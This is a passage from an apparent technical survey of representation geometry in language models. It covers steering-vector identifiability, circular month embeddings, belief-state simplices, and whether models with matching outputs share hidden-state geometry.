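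Trained models have similar thresholds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) changed the hidden state after the first layer step by step from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. Such a path typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. Untrained models had no such stable regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size.

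Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they had to rotate an early hidden state towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, before the hidden state near the output moved by a set amount. They tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect was almost zero for small rotations and strong for larger ones. When they measured the response by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive.

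They then pushed along two directions at once. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the sizes of the two components, each as a fraction of the push that would be enough on its own. The combinations that just reach the threshold fitted the curve

$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1$$

Any response that depends on a quadratic formula, as the pullback metric assumes, would give an ellipse, with $p = 2$. Random directions came close to this, at 2.03. Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, computed from pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home", averaged 2.42. An equal mixture of two concepts therefore needs a push only about 6% longer than a quadratic formula predicts, but the difference was consistent across the models, and no choice of $G$ can reproduce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that later layers correct small errors while letting real concepts through. They also allow that later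 layers may instead pull disturbed states back towards the activation manifold, the curved surface near which naturally occurring hidden states lie.

The metric is a local approximation, but it can still help choose a direction to push when the push is too large for it to predict the size of the output change well. Picozzi predicted how much less disturbance steering with the metric would cause than ordinary steering. The measured advantage averaged 92% of the prediction for the smallest interventions and 76% for the largest. Wang and colleagues used an artificial model whose best direction they could compute exactly, and took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which they could guarantee the quadratic formula. The formula's direction still matched the best one almost perfectly, with a cosine of at least 0.997.

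### From context to prediction

The effect of an intervention also depends on its depth. Haim and McNamee (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*. They used 144 prompts with questions such as which month is four months from March, and compared only the logits of the twelve months. By that measure, the models were right on 95%, 85% and 70% of the prompts, respectively.

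At each layer, they tried two kinds of intervention. The first changed the question. To turn "March" into "June", they added the difference between the average hidden states for these two starting months to the hidden state at the month's position. They did the same for the number of months. The second changed the answer. They added the difference between the average hidden states for two predicted months to the hidden state at the last token. They measured how far each intervention shifted the logits from the old answer towards the new one.

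Changing the question worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked best in the last third. The crossover came at a similar depth for questions about days of the week and hours on a clock. This is partly because a change at the month's original position comes too late once attention has copied the month to the last position. In the early layers, the last token's hidden state probably contains little about the answer, so the averages for two predicted months hardly differ. The crossover therefore reflects where information moves as well as any change in how the layers compute.

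Haim and McNamee then asked which part of the geometry corresponds to the prediction. They took passages from Wikipedia, a thousand for each condition, and compared hidden states taken near the end of different passages. For every pair they measured the angle, the Euclidean distance and the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions (averaged over both orders). When both tokens were full stops, angle and distance both corresponded more closely to the difference in predictions as depth increased. When the tokens were different words, the angle was unrelated to the difference in early layers and positively correlated with it in late ones. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to it, and was sometimes negatively correlated. The two measures can disagree because

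$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta$$

so distance also depends on the lengths, or norms, of the vectors, and in these late layers the norms varied in ways that had little to do with the prediction. With the words of each passage shuffled, the angles had no consistent relation to predictions either.

Interventions gave a matching result. In the late layers, rotating the last token's hidden state towards another answer without changing its norm changed the model's preferred month. Changing only the norm had almost no effect at any depth. This lack of effect is weak evidence because the researchers set the norm to the other month's average, and if the months have similar averages, the hidden state barely changed.

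The norm of a hidden state can hardly matter at the end of the network, because the rescaling before the unembedding removes it. Haim and McNamee suggest that the norm sets how sharp the output distribution is, but this would require the norm to remain after the rescaling. In earlier layers, the norm can still matter, because later layers add updates to the vector, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. It is harder to explain why replacing the direction of "March" with the average direction of "June" had little effect in the early layers, since one would expect this to be almost the same as changing the word.

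### Many steering vectors with similar effects

If other directions work as well as a given steering vector, its success alone doesn't justify interpreting it as the model's own direction for a trait such as formality, though researchers often do so. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such equally effective directions normally exist. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely, up to stated changes such as rescaling.

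Their proof is short. Add $\alpha v$ to a hidden state, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. In the linear approximation the logits change by $\alpha Jv$. If $v_0$ is in the null space of $J$, then

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta Jv_0 = Jv$$

for every number $\beta$. Unless $v$ is itself a multiple of $v_0$, this gives infinitely many vectors that point in different directions and have the same effect. In the running example at (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (4,3,−3) both raise the logit of "father" by 1 and leave the other two logits unchanged.

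The argument is correct for one prompt if the Jacobian has a null space. But Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalent vectors as ones that give the same output for every prompt, and their proof uses one null space for all prompts. The states (0,0,0) and (6,0,0) show how this can fail. The general version requires a single direction that is null for every prompt.

Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits. For each trait, they computed a vector $v$ by averaging the difference in hidden states at a middle layer over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered with $v$ alone, or with $v$ plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the responses to 100 test prompts. The effect size (Cohen's $d$) is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers conventionally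 treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean effect size was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

They also compared $v$ with the direction in which the hidden states for the same prompts varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the classifier scores differed by an effect size of only 0.19.

These results don't show that the added vectors lie in the null space. A vector at right angles to $v$ can have a large effect of its own. In the running example, (0,1,0) is at right angles to (1,0,0) and raises "mother" as much as (1,0,0) raises "father". The added vectors in the main test also had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ is much longer, adding them barely changes it.

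To estimate the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected hidden states from 200 prompts, counted the directions in which these varied noticeably (57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen), and treated all other directions as null. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null whatever the later layers do. It also measures where hidden states vary, while the null space depends on which changes the later layers don't carry through to the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check the estimate against the Jacobian.

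The strongest evidence against the null-space interpretation is the paper's own comparison of logits. The table gives the distance between the logits with and without $v$, and the further distance they moved when a random vector as long as $v$ was added to $v$.

| Trait | Qwen: effect of $v$ | Qwen: added vector | Llama: effect of $v$ | Llama: added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
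| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

A null vector would barely move the logits. The random vector moved them 85% to 105% as much as $v$ did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Some of this movement may be a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't affect the probabilities, but the table doesn't support calling the two interventions equivalent.

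Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because the added vector moved the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did. The ratio was about 0.7 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. However, replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector of the same length moves the hidden state about 1.41 times as far as adding that vector to $v$. If the logits moved in proportion to that distance, the ratio would be 0.71, which is close to Qwen's. Llama's lower ratios need further explanation.

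The classifier scores weren't always close either. On prompts from several environments, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifiers, but the effect size is the difference in scores divided by their spread, so more noise alone probably wouldn't raise it that much.

The proposition holds in its linearised form, for a single prompt or for prompts that share a null direction. The experiments also support a weaker practical claim that a coarse behavioural test can't identify a unique direction. A classifier that reduces a whole response to one formality score discards most of the change in the logits, so very different interventions can get the same score. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides separate evidence. It trained steering vectors to reproduce the hidden states that a written instruction produces, and different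 training methods found vectors that did this about equally well despite having low cosine similarity. These methods intervened at every layer, so they could also have distributed the change differently across layers.

Testing each additional prompt or logit rules out some of the candidate vectors. If several remain, choosing one requires an extra rule. Wang and colleagues choose the shortest vector among those that disturb the output equally little. But which vector is shortest depends on the coordinates, and changing the model's weights can change the coordinates even when every output stays the same.

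## How training data and the prediction task shape the geometry

Although the coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary, the same shapes appear in many models. Months lie on a loop, historical years lie on an open curve, and word pairs that differ in the same concept, such as gender, differ by similar vectors. In simplified models, researchers have derived these shapes from the statistics of text and the task of predicting it.

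### Why the months form a circle

The simplest case is a word-embedding model such as word2vec, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that a symmetry in these co-occurrence frequencies places the vectors for the months on a circle.

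Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that two nearby words are $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word $i$. For unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_iP_j$. The following quantity is positive if two words occur together more often than that, and negative if they do so less often:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Training a model like word2vec is approximately finding vectors whose dot products match $M$ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. With enough dimensions, the arrangement of the months therefore depends only on the 12-by-12 block of $M$ for pairs of months.

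The main assumption is that each entry in this block depends only on the time between the two months, so the entry for January and March is the same as the entry for June and August. Each row is then the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. To reproduce the matrix, the word vectors must have these waves as their coordinates, scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues. The sine and cosine with a period of one year together trace a circle.

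A version with four seasons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. After we subtract their average, the vectors are

| Season | Yearly cosine | Yearly sine | Half-yearly wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

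The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in calendar order. The last one moves them alternately up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle, and the month vectors bend in the same way. Symmetry alone guarantees that the coordinates are waves, but not which wave is strongest. The yearly wave is strongest here because seasons further apart have lower values. If we swapped the values for neighbours and opposites, the half-yearly wave would be strongest, and the main division would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

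Historical years don't form a cycle, so their curve is open, but its coordinates are still waves. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, which explains why a linear probe can recover the year from the vectors. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves it uses.

### How well the derivation holds up

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They used the same text to estimate how quickly $M$ falls with time, and the predicted curves closely matched the vectors for both months and years. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that the symmetry fails there.

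Similar shapes appeared in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For American states, a theory in which $M$ depends only on distance predicts patterns that vary slowly across the map. The researchers found such patterns in Gemma too, but only after leaving out its strongest pattern, which reflected whether a state's name took up two tokens. The evidence from Gemma consists mainly of matching plots, and the proof doesn't cover transformers.

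Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful even for word vectors. The simplest version requires $M$ to have no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. The theory still predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, though usually not their overall scale. The proof also assumes particular starting values for the two vectors word2vec learns for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other leaves every dot product unchanged, as in the weekday example, so the training objective doesn't distinguish a circle from an ellipse. The proof gets a circle from the starting values it assumes.

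The most surprising test removed the month-to-month statistics altogether. The researchers set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors would have to reproduce those zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out of the calculation of the main directions because it is also a verb.)

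The model recovered the circle from how the months co-occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". In a smaller test, the circle also reappeared with only the months and ten seasonal words, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore it. The theory explains this by treating the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words. The yearly wave gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144. A model with limited dimensions keeps the strongest waves, so it can still represent the circle after those entries are deleted.

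### Why concepts become directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains linear directions with a different hidden-variable model, which describes the world as a list of yes-or-no concepts. Each token fixes all of them, so "king" is royal and male. A context fixes only some, as when "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

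For a context with final hidden state $h$, the softmax gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king})}{p(\text{queen})} = h\cdot(w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{queen}})$$

If the model gives the same odds of male to female for every word pair, in every context that leaves gender open, then $h\cdot(w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{queen}})$ equals $h\cdot(w_{\text{man}}-w_{\text{woman}})$ for all those contexts. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all those hidden states. Equal odds in the data thus produce the shared direction, and dual steering also needed equal odds for its guarantee. The argument depends on the softmax, which makes the log of a probability ratio equal to the dot product of the hidden state with a difference of unembeddings.

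Equal odds are a natural assumption if gender is independent of every other concept, which is rarely true in real text. The assumption also covers contexts where neither word of a pair could appear. Jiang and colleagues call it stringent and add a second argument that doesn't need it.

That argument concerns contexts that settle the concept, such as one that makes clear the ruler is a woman, where "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart. In a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) turns the difference vector towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every word pair, so all the difference vectors turn towards this direction, and the cosine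 between any two approaches 1. If the hidden states are trained too, and all the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles to one another, the differences between hidden states also converge to this direction.

Much of this conclusion comes from the simplification. The theorem isolates one concept and two contexts, so the problem is the same for every pair. The model also has no layers, because each context has its own adjustable vector. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97 in every setting. In Meta's LLaMA-2, difference vectors for the same concept aligned only partly, and those for different concepts were nearly at right angles.

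Later work explains both these directions and the circles with one theory. Karkada and colleagues extend a 2025 result by Korchinski and colleagues, who derived the "king" and "queen" parallelogram from word co-occurrence. In the extended model, every word has a time of year and several yes-or-no attributes, which affect co-occurrence independently. The time of year produces waves, each attribute produces a single axis, and the waves and axes lie in perpendicular subspaces.

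### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order, but a language model has to use everything in the prompt. Research on belief states derives a geometry for this task from the theory of optimal prediction. It starts with a hidden Markov process, which moves randomly between its own hidden states and emits tokens that only partly reveal those states.

The standard example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then puts out the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the others with probability 0.075. The best possible predictor can't see the state, but it can keep track of the probability of each one. This list of three probabilities, $\eta$, is its belief. After token $x$, the new belief is

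$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another and putting out $x$. For example, staying in state 1 and putting out A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, while moving from state 1 to state 2 and putting out A has a probability of only 0.05 × 0.075, or about 0.004.

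The predictor starts with a belief of one third for each state, and a possible move leaves this unchanged. Suppose the first token is A, which matches state 1. Multiplying by each state's probability of producing A gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum, one third, gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next token, allowing for a possible move changes the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Suppose that token is B. Multiplying by each state's probability of producing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009). The sum, 0.163, was the predicted probability of B, and dividing by it gives the new belief.

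| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.67 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Three probabilities that sum to one specify a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. (With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex.) The beliefs for all possible token sequences form a fractal inside the triangle.

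Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences of these tokens, without any information about the hidden states that generated them. They used linear regression to map the transformer's own 64-dimensional final hidden states to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

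In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so any good predictor must have information about the belief in its final layer. It is less obvious that the map from the final hidden state to the belief should be linear, because the hidden state is linearly related to the logits and the belief to the probabilities.

A second process gives a stronger test. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Because both random bits are unpredictable, a predictor expecting the first has the same next-token probabilities as one expecting the second, but different beliefs about what follows. Shai and colleagues recovered these beliefs by combining the hidden states from all layers, but couldn't recover them from any single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95,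 compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This shows that the model keeps distinctions that don't affect the next-token probabilities. The figures don't describe the geometry of the hidden states as a whole, because the regression selected the part that best fits the beliefs.

Good prediction doesn't strictly require this geometry. A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token and must keep everything relevant to the future in that state, but a transformer can attend to earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the random-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear map therefore results from training as well as from the task.

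### What the network adds

The same group went on to study how a transformer computes beliefs. The exact update processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and the feed-forward update then transforms the result into the correct beliefs. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the theory predicts that a token's influence is multiplied by $1-3x$ with every step back. One-layer transformers trained on Mess3 closely followed this pattern. When $x$ exceeds one third, the factor is negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should fail to reproduce the pattern and two should succeed, as Piotrowski and colleagues found.

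Training can also favour a geometry that isn't the best for prediction. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into single tokens. A full belief about all five needs 242 dimensions, but if the processes are independent, separate beliefs need only ten. The trained transformer used about 11, with the beliefs about different processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes the beliefs depend on each other, so keeping them separate loses information. The transformer's representation still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and expanded only later.

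The evidence on whether belief geometry depends on a network's architecture is mixed. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found it in transformers and recurrent networks but not in untrained ones, and concluded that it depends little on architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a difference between architectures in networks that predicted the steps of random grid walks constrained to end at set points. After the first attention step, transformers had a clear linear code for position and time. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but had no separate stage with this code.

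### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

Nobody can compute the correct beliefs for real language, because nobody knows the hidden process behind it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose hidden states fill a simplex. It found 13 candidates, but only three showed a highly significant advantage for position near a corner over single features in predicting the text. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

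Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead added a known hidden variable to ordinary text. As Gemma-2-2B wrote the text, one of eight unrelated vectors shifted its hidden states at each token. The active vector usually stayed the same, and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on this text. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active vector with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control network whose training text used the same vectors but switched between them in any order. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising each vector's effect on the text, and the ring added little.

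Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves lay on a ring, separately from whether the network tracks beliefs about them. Averaged over all tokens, the hidden states for the eight states formed a clear ring in the correct order. But memory of the recent text could produce this ring on its own, because the previous state was always a neighbour and would pull each state's average towards those of its neighbours. Using only text from before the first switch removed this problem, and the ring disappeared from the two main directions. A weaker ring remained, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. It explained 38% of the variation between the averages, compared with the 29% expected from an arbitrary order. In the control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

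The ring student and this control were trained on text with different switching patterns, so the comparison is evidence that the data caused the ring. It doesn't show that the ring affects the network's predictions. Jerpelea didn't intervene on the hidden states and describes the evidence about the ring as correlational.

### A match through a common cause

Training data shape both the hidden states and the outputs, so the two can match even if the matching part of the hidden state has no effect on the outputs. A word2vec model places the months on a circle even though it doesn't answer questions about dates. Finding the same circle in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to count months.

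We can build an extreme case from the weekday example. Each final hidden state now has nine numbers. The first two place the answer on the circle of radius 4, and the other seven are slots for the days, with a 1 in the correct day's slot and 0 in the rest. Every unembedding has 0 in the first two positions, so only the slots affect the output. Friday's unembedding has 4 in the Friday slot, 2.5 in the Thursday and Saturday slots, and negative numbers in the other slots, and the other days follow the same pattern. The model gives exactly the same probabilities as before, and the circle matches them just as well. However, the answer changes only if we move the 1 from Friday's slot to Saturday's, not if we move the circle part from Friday to Saturday. The slots that produce the output have no circular shape, because their seven patterns are equally far apart.

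A trained model could contain a circle that it doesn't use. If co-occurrence puts the days on a circle in the token embeddings, the residual stream can carry that circle through the layers, and attention can copy it to the last position along with whatever the model does use. The close match that Wurgaft and colleagues found between hidden states and outputs would be just as likely if the model didn't use the circle.

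Training time can also be a common cause. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps, and both their predictions and their fit to the correct beliefs improved steadily. Better beliefs may have improved the predictions, but longer training could also have improved each separately, and Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation. In a single run ten times as long, the fit to the correct beliefs eventually worsened, then began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent these beliefs exactly, so the model may have been converging on an approximation instead.

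None of this shows that the geometry is unused, since we would expect a match whether or not the model uses it. Better training data can't settle the question. Jerpelea proposes linking similar concepts, such as colours, in a sequence unrelated to their similarity, which would show whether meaning or sequence shapes the geometry, but not whether the output depends on it. To test that, we have to change the hidden states while keeping the text the same.

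## Models with the same outputs and different geometry

Another way to test the link between geometry and behaviour is to hold a model's outputs fixed and see how much its geometry can vary. If all models with the same outputs had the same geometry, a shape such as the weekday circle would follow from what the model does, not from an accident of one training run. In the final layer, outputs that match exactly determine the geometry up to a linear change of coordinates. A near match guarantees much less, and in the hidden layers of small networks even an exact match barely constrains distances and angles.

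### When the outputs determine the final layer

Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same number of coordinates in their final hidden states, and they give every token the same probability after every text. They may differ in depth, architecture and training. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about such models. Under the diversity condition, a single invertible matrix turns all the final hidden states of one model into those of the other.

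The proof uses the fact that the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between their unembeddings. Let $w_0$ be the unembedding of a reference token, and let primes mark the second model. Since the models agree on every ratio,

$$h(x)\cdot(w_y-w_0) = h'(x)\cdot(w'_y-w'_0)$$

for every text $x$ and token $y$. If the hidden states have $d$ coordinates, we choose $d$ tokens and make their differences $w_y-w_0$ the columns of a matrix $L$. The same tokens give a matrix $L'$ for the second model. Then $L^{\top}h(x) = L'^{\top}h'(x)$, and therefore

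$$h(x) = A\,h'(x), \qquad A = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every text.

One of the diversity condition's two requirements is that the differences between unembeddings span the space, so that every direction in the hidden state affects the ratio of some pair of probabilities. If they don't span it, no choice of tokens makes $L$ invertible. The weekday model with an unused circle fails this requirement, because its outputs would be the same with any other shape in place of the circle.

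The hidden states must also span the space, which guarantees that $A$ is invertible. If every text gave the three-token model a hidden state of the form $(a,0)$, the second coordinate of each unembedding would never affect the output, and two models could agree on every text even if their unembeddings for "mother" were unrelated. The condition also requires more tokens than coordinates. Language models have far more, though a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee that either set of vectors spans the space.

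Hidden states related by an invertible matrix can still have very different geometry. If we change the unembeddings of "father", "mother" and "friend" to (1,1), (0,1) and (0,0), and change every hidden state $(a,b)$ to $(a-b,\,b)$, the outputs stay the same. The states (4,0) and (0,4), which have equal lengths and lie at right angles, become (4,0) and (−4,4), which have lengths of 4 and 5.66 and an angle of 135 degrees between them. Their midpoint (2,2) becomes (0,2), which is still the midpoint. In general, straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and every linear probe has a counterpart in the other model that gives the same readings. But as with the stretched weekday circle, the outputs don't determine distances or angles. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that the two sets of hidden states can also differ by a constant shift if the final layer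 adds a fixed number to each logit.

### Nearly the same outputs

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even if the KL divergence between two models' predictions is small, one model's hidden states need not be close to a linear transformation of the other's.

We can reproduce their construction with the weekday circle. The first model keeps the days in calendar order. In the second, the order around the circle is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, and each day's unembedding moves together with its hidden states. Both models give the correct day the same high probability, and their outputs differ only in how they rank the wrong answers. When the answer is Friday, the first model's next choices are Thursday and Saturday, and the second model's are Wednesday and Sunday. No matrix relates the two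 arrangements even roughly, since the best linear prediction of a day's place in the second model from its place in the first is always the centre of the circle.

Now we lengthen all the unembeddings in both models and leave the hidden states alone.

| Length of unembeddings | Probability of the correct day | KL divergence, first model to second | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.82 | 11 |
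| 3 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.00004 | 106 |

The KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero, while their geometries remain just as different. This happens because KL divergence weights each difference in the models' predictions by the token's probability, and the predictions differ only for tokens that are becoming very unlikely. But the theorem's proof relies on the ratios between the probabilities of all tokens, including the unlikely ones, and the two models' ratios move further apart.

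In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. They compared the hidden states by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a matrix relates the two sets exactly and 0 if they have no linear relation. The correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on a dataset with one right answer per input and still have unrelated geometries.

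Ordinary text is harder to fit in this way because it often has several likely continuations. Suppose some texts made Thursday and Friday equally likely and every other day unlikely. The first model could represent these texts with a hidden state between the two days. In the second model, Thursday and Friday lie almost opposite each other, and no hidden state makes them the two most likely days. Varied contexts therefore rule out some rearrangements, though perhaps not all, since most of the vocabulary has almost no probability in any given context.

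Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional final hidden state on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs differed even though they performed about equally well. Ten classes are also crowded in two dimensions, so the order of neighbours may vary more than it would in a larger space.

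### A stricter comparison of outputs

Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance based on log-probabilities, which counts the unlikely tokens that KL divergence can overlook. For each token, they take the log of its probability relative to a reference token, divide by how much this value varies across inputs, and measure how much the difference between the two models changes from input to input. They make the same comparison across tokens for each input, and the distance is essentially the largest of the results. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the models' final hidden states is at most $2d\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the linear changes allowed by the theorem.

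This guarantee is weak for large models because it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$, or about 0.0001 for hidden states with 4,096 numbers. In the simulation with growing unembeddings, the distance stayed near 1.32, so it reflected the difference that the KL divergence missed. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

A simpler measure works too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the root mean squared distance $D$ between the two models' logits, after shifting each set of logits to average zero. They prove that

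$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{D^2}{d\,\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the $d$ directions in which they vary. In the weekday example $D$ grows as the KL divergence falls, as the last column of the table shows.

A small KL divergence does imply a small $D$ if no token ever has a probability below some $\tau$, but the relation is very loose:

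$$D^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.00001, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 53 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that $D^2$ is below about 53,000.

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs, and the measure used to compare those outputs affects how closely the student's representations match the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise KL divergence and others to match logits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.76 for the logit students, although their accuracy was similar. The researchers also used a dataset of bird images with 33 attributes, such as crest colour, and a teacher trained to encode these attributes linearly. Linear probes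 on the KL students identified the attributes barely better than chance, which is 3%, while probes on one kind of logit student came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. The KL students were nevertheless better at naming the species.

So a student can learn a teacher's answers without learning its linearly readable concepts, and a probe-based monitor built for the teacher may not work on the student. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the measure. On the bird images, the logit students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did, so part of their advantage may come from a closer overall match.

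### Reshaping a hidden layer

The geometry can vary more before the final layer, because later layers can undo what earlier ones do. Here the weights change while the output stays the same for every input, unlike the case of non-unique steering vectors, where different changes to one fixed model had similar effects.

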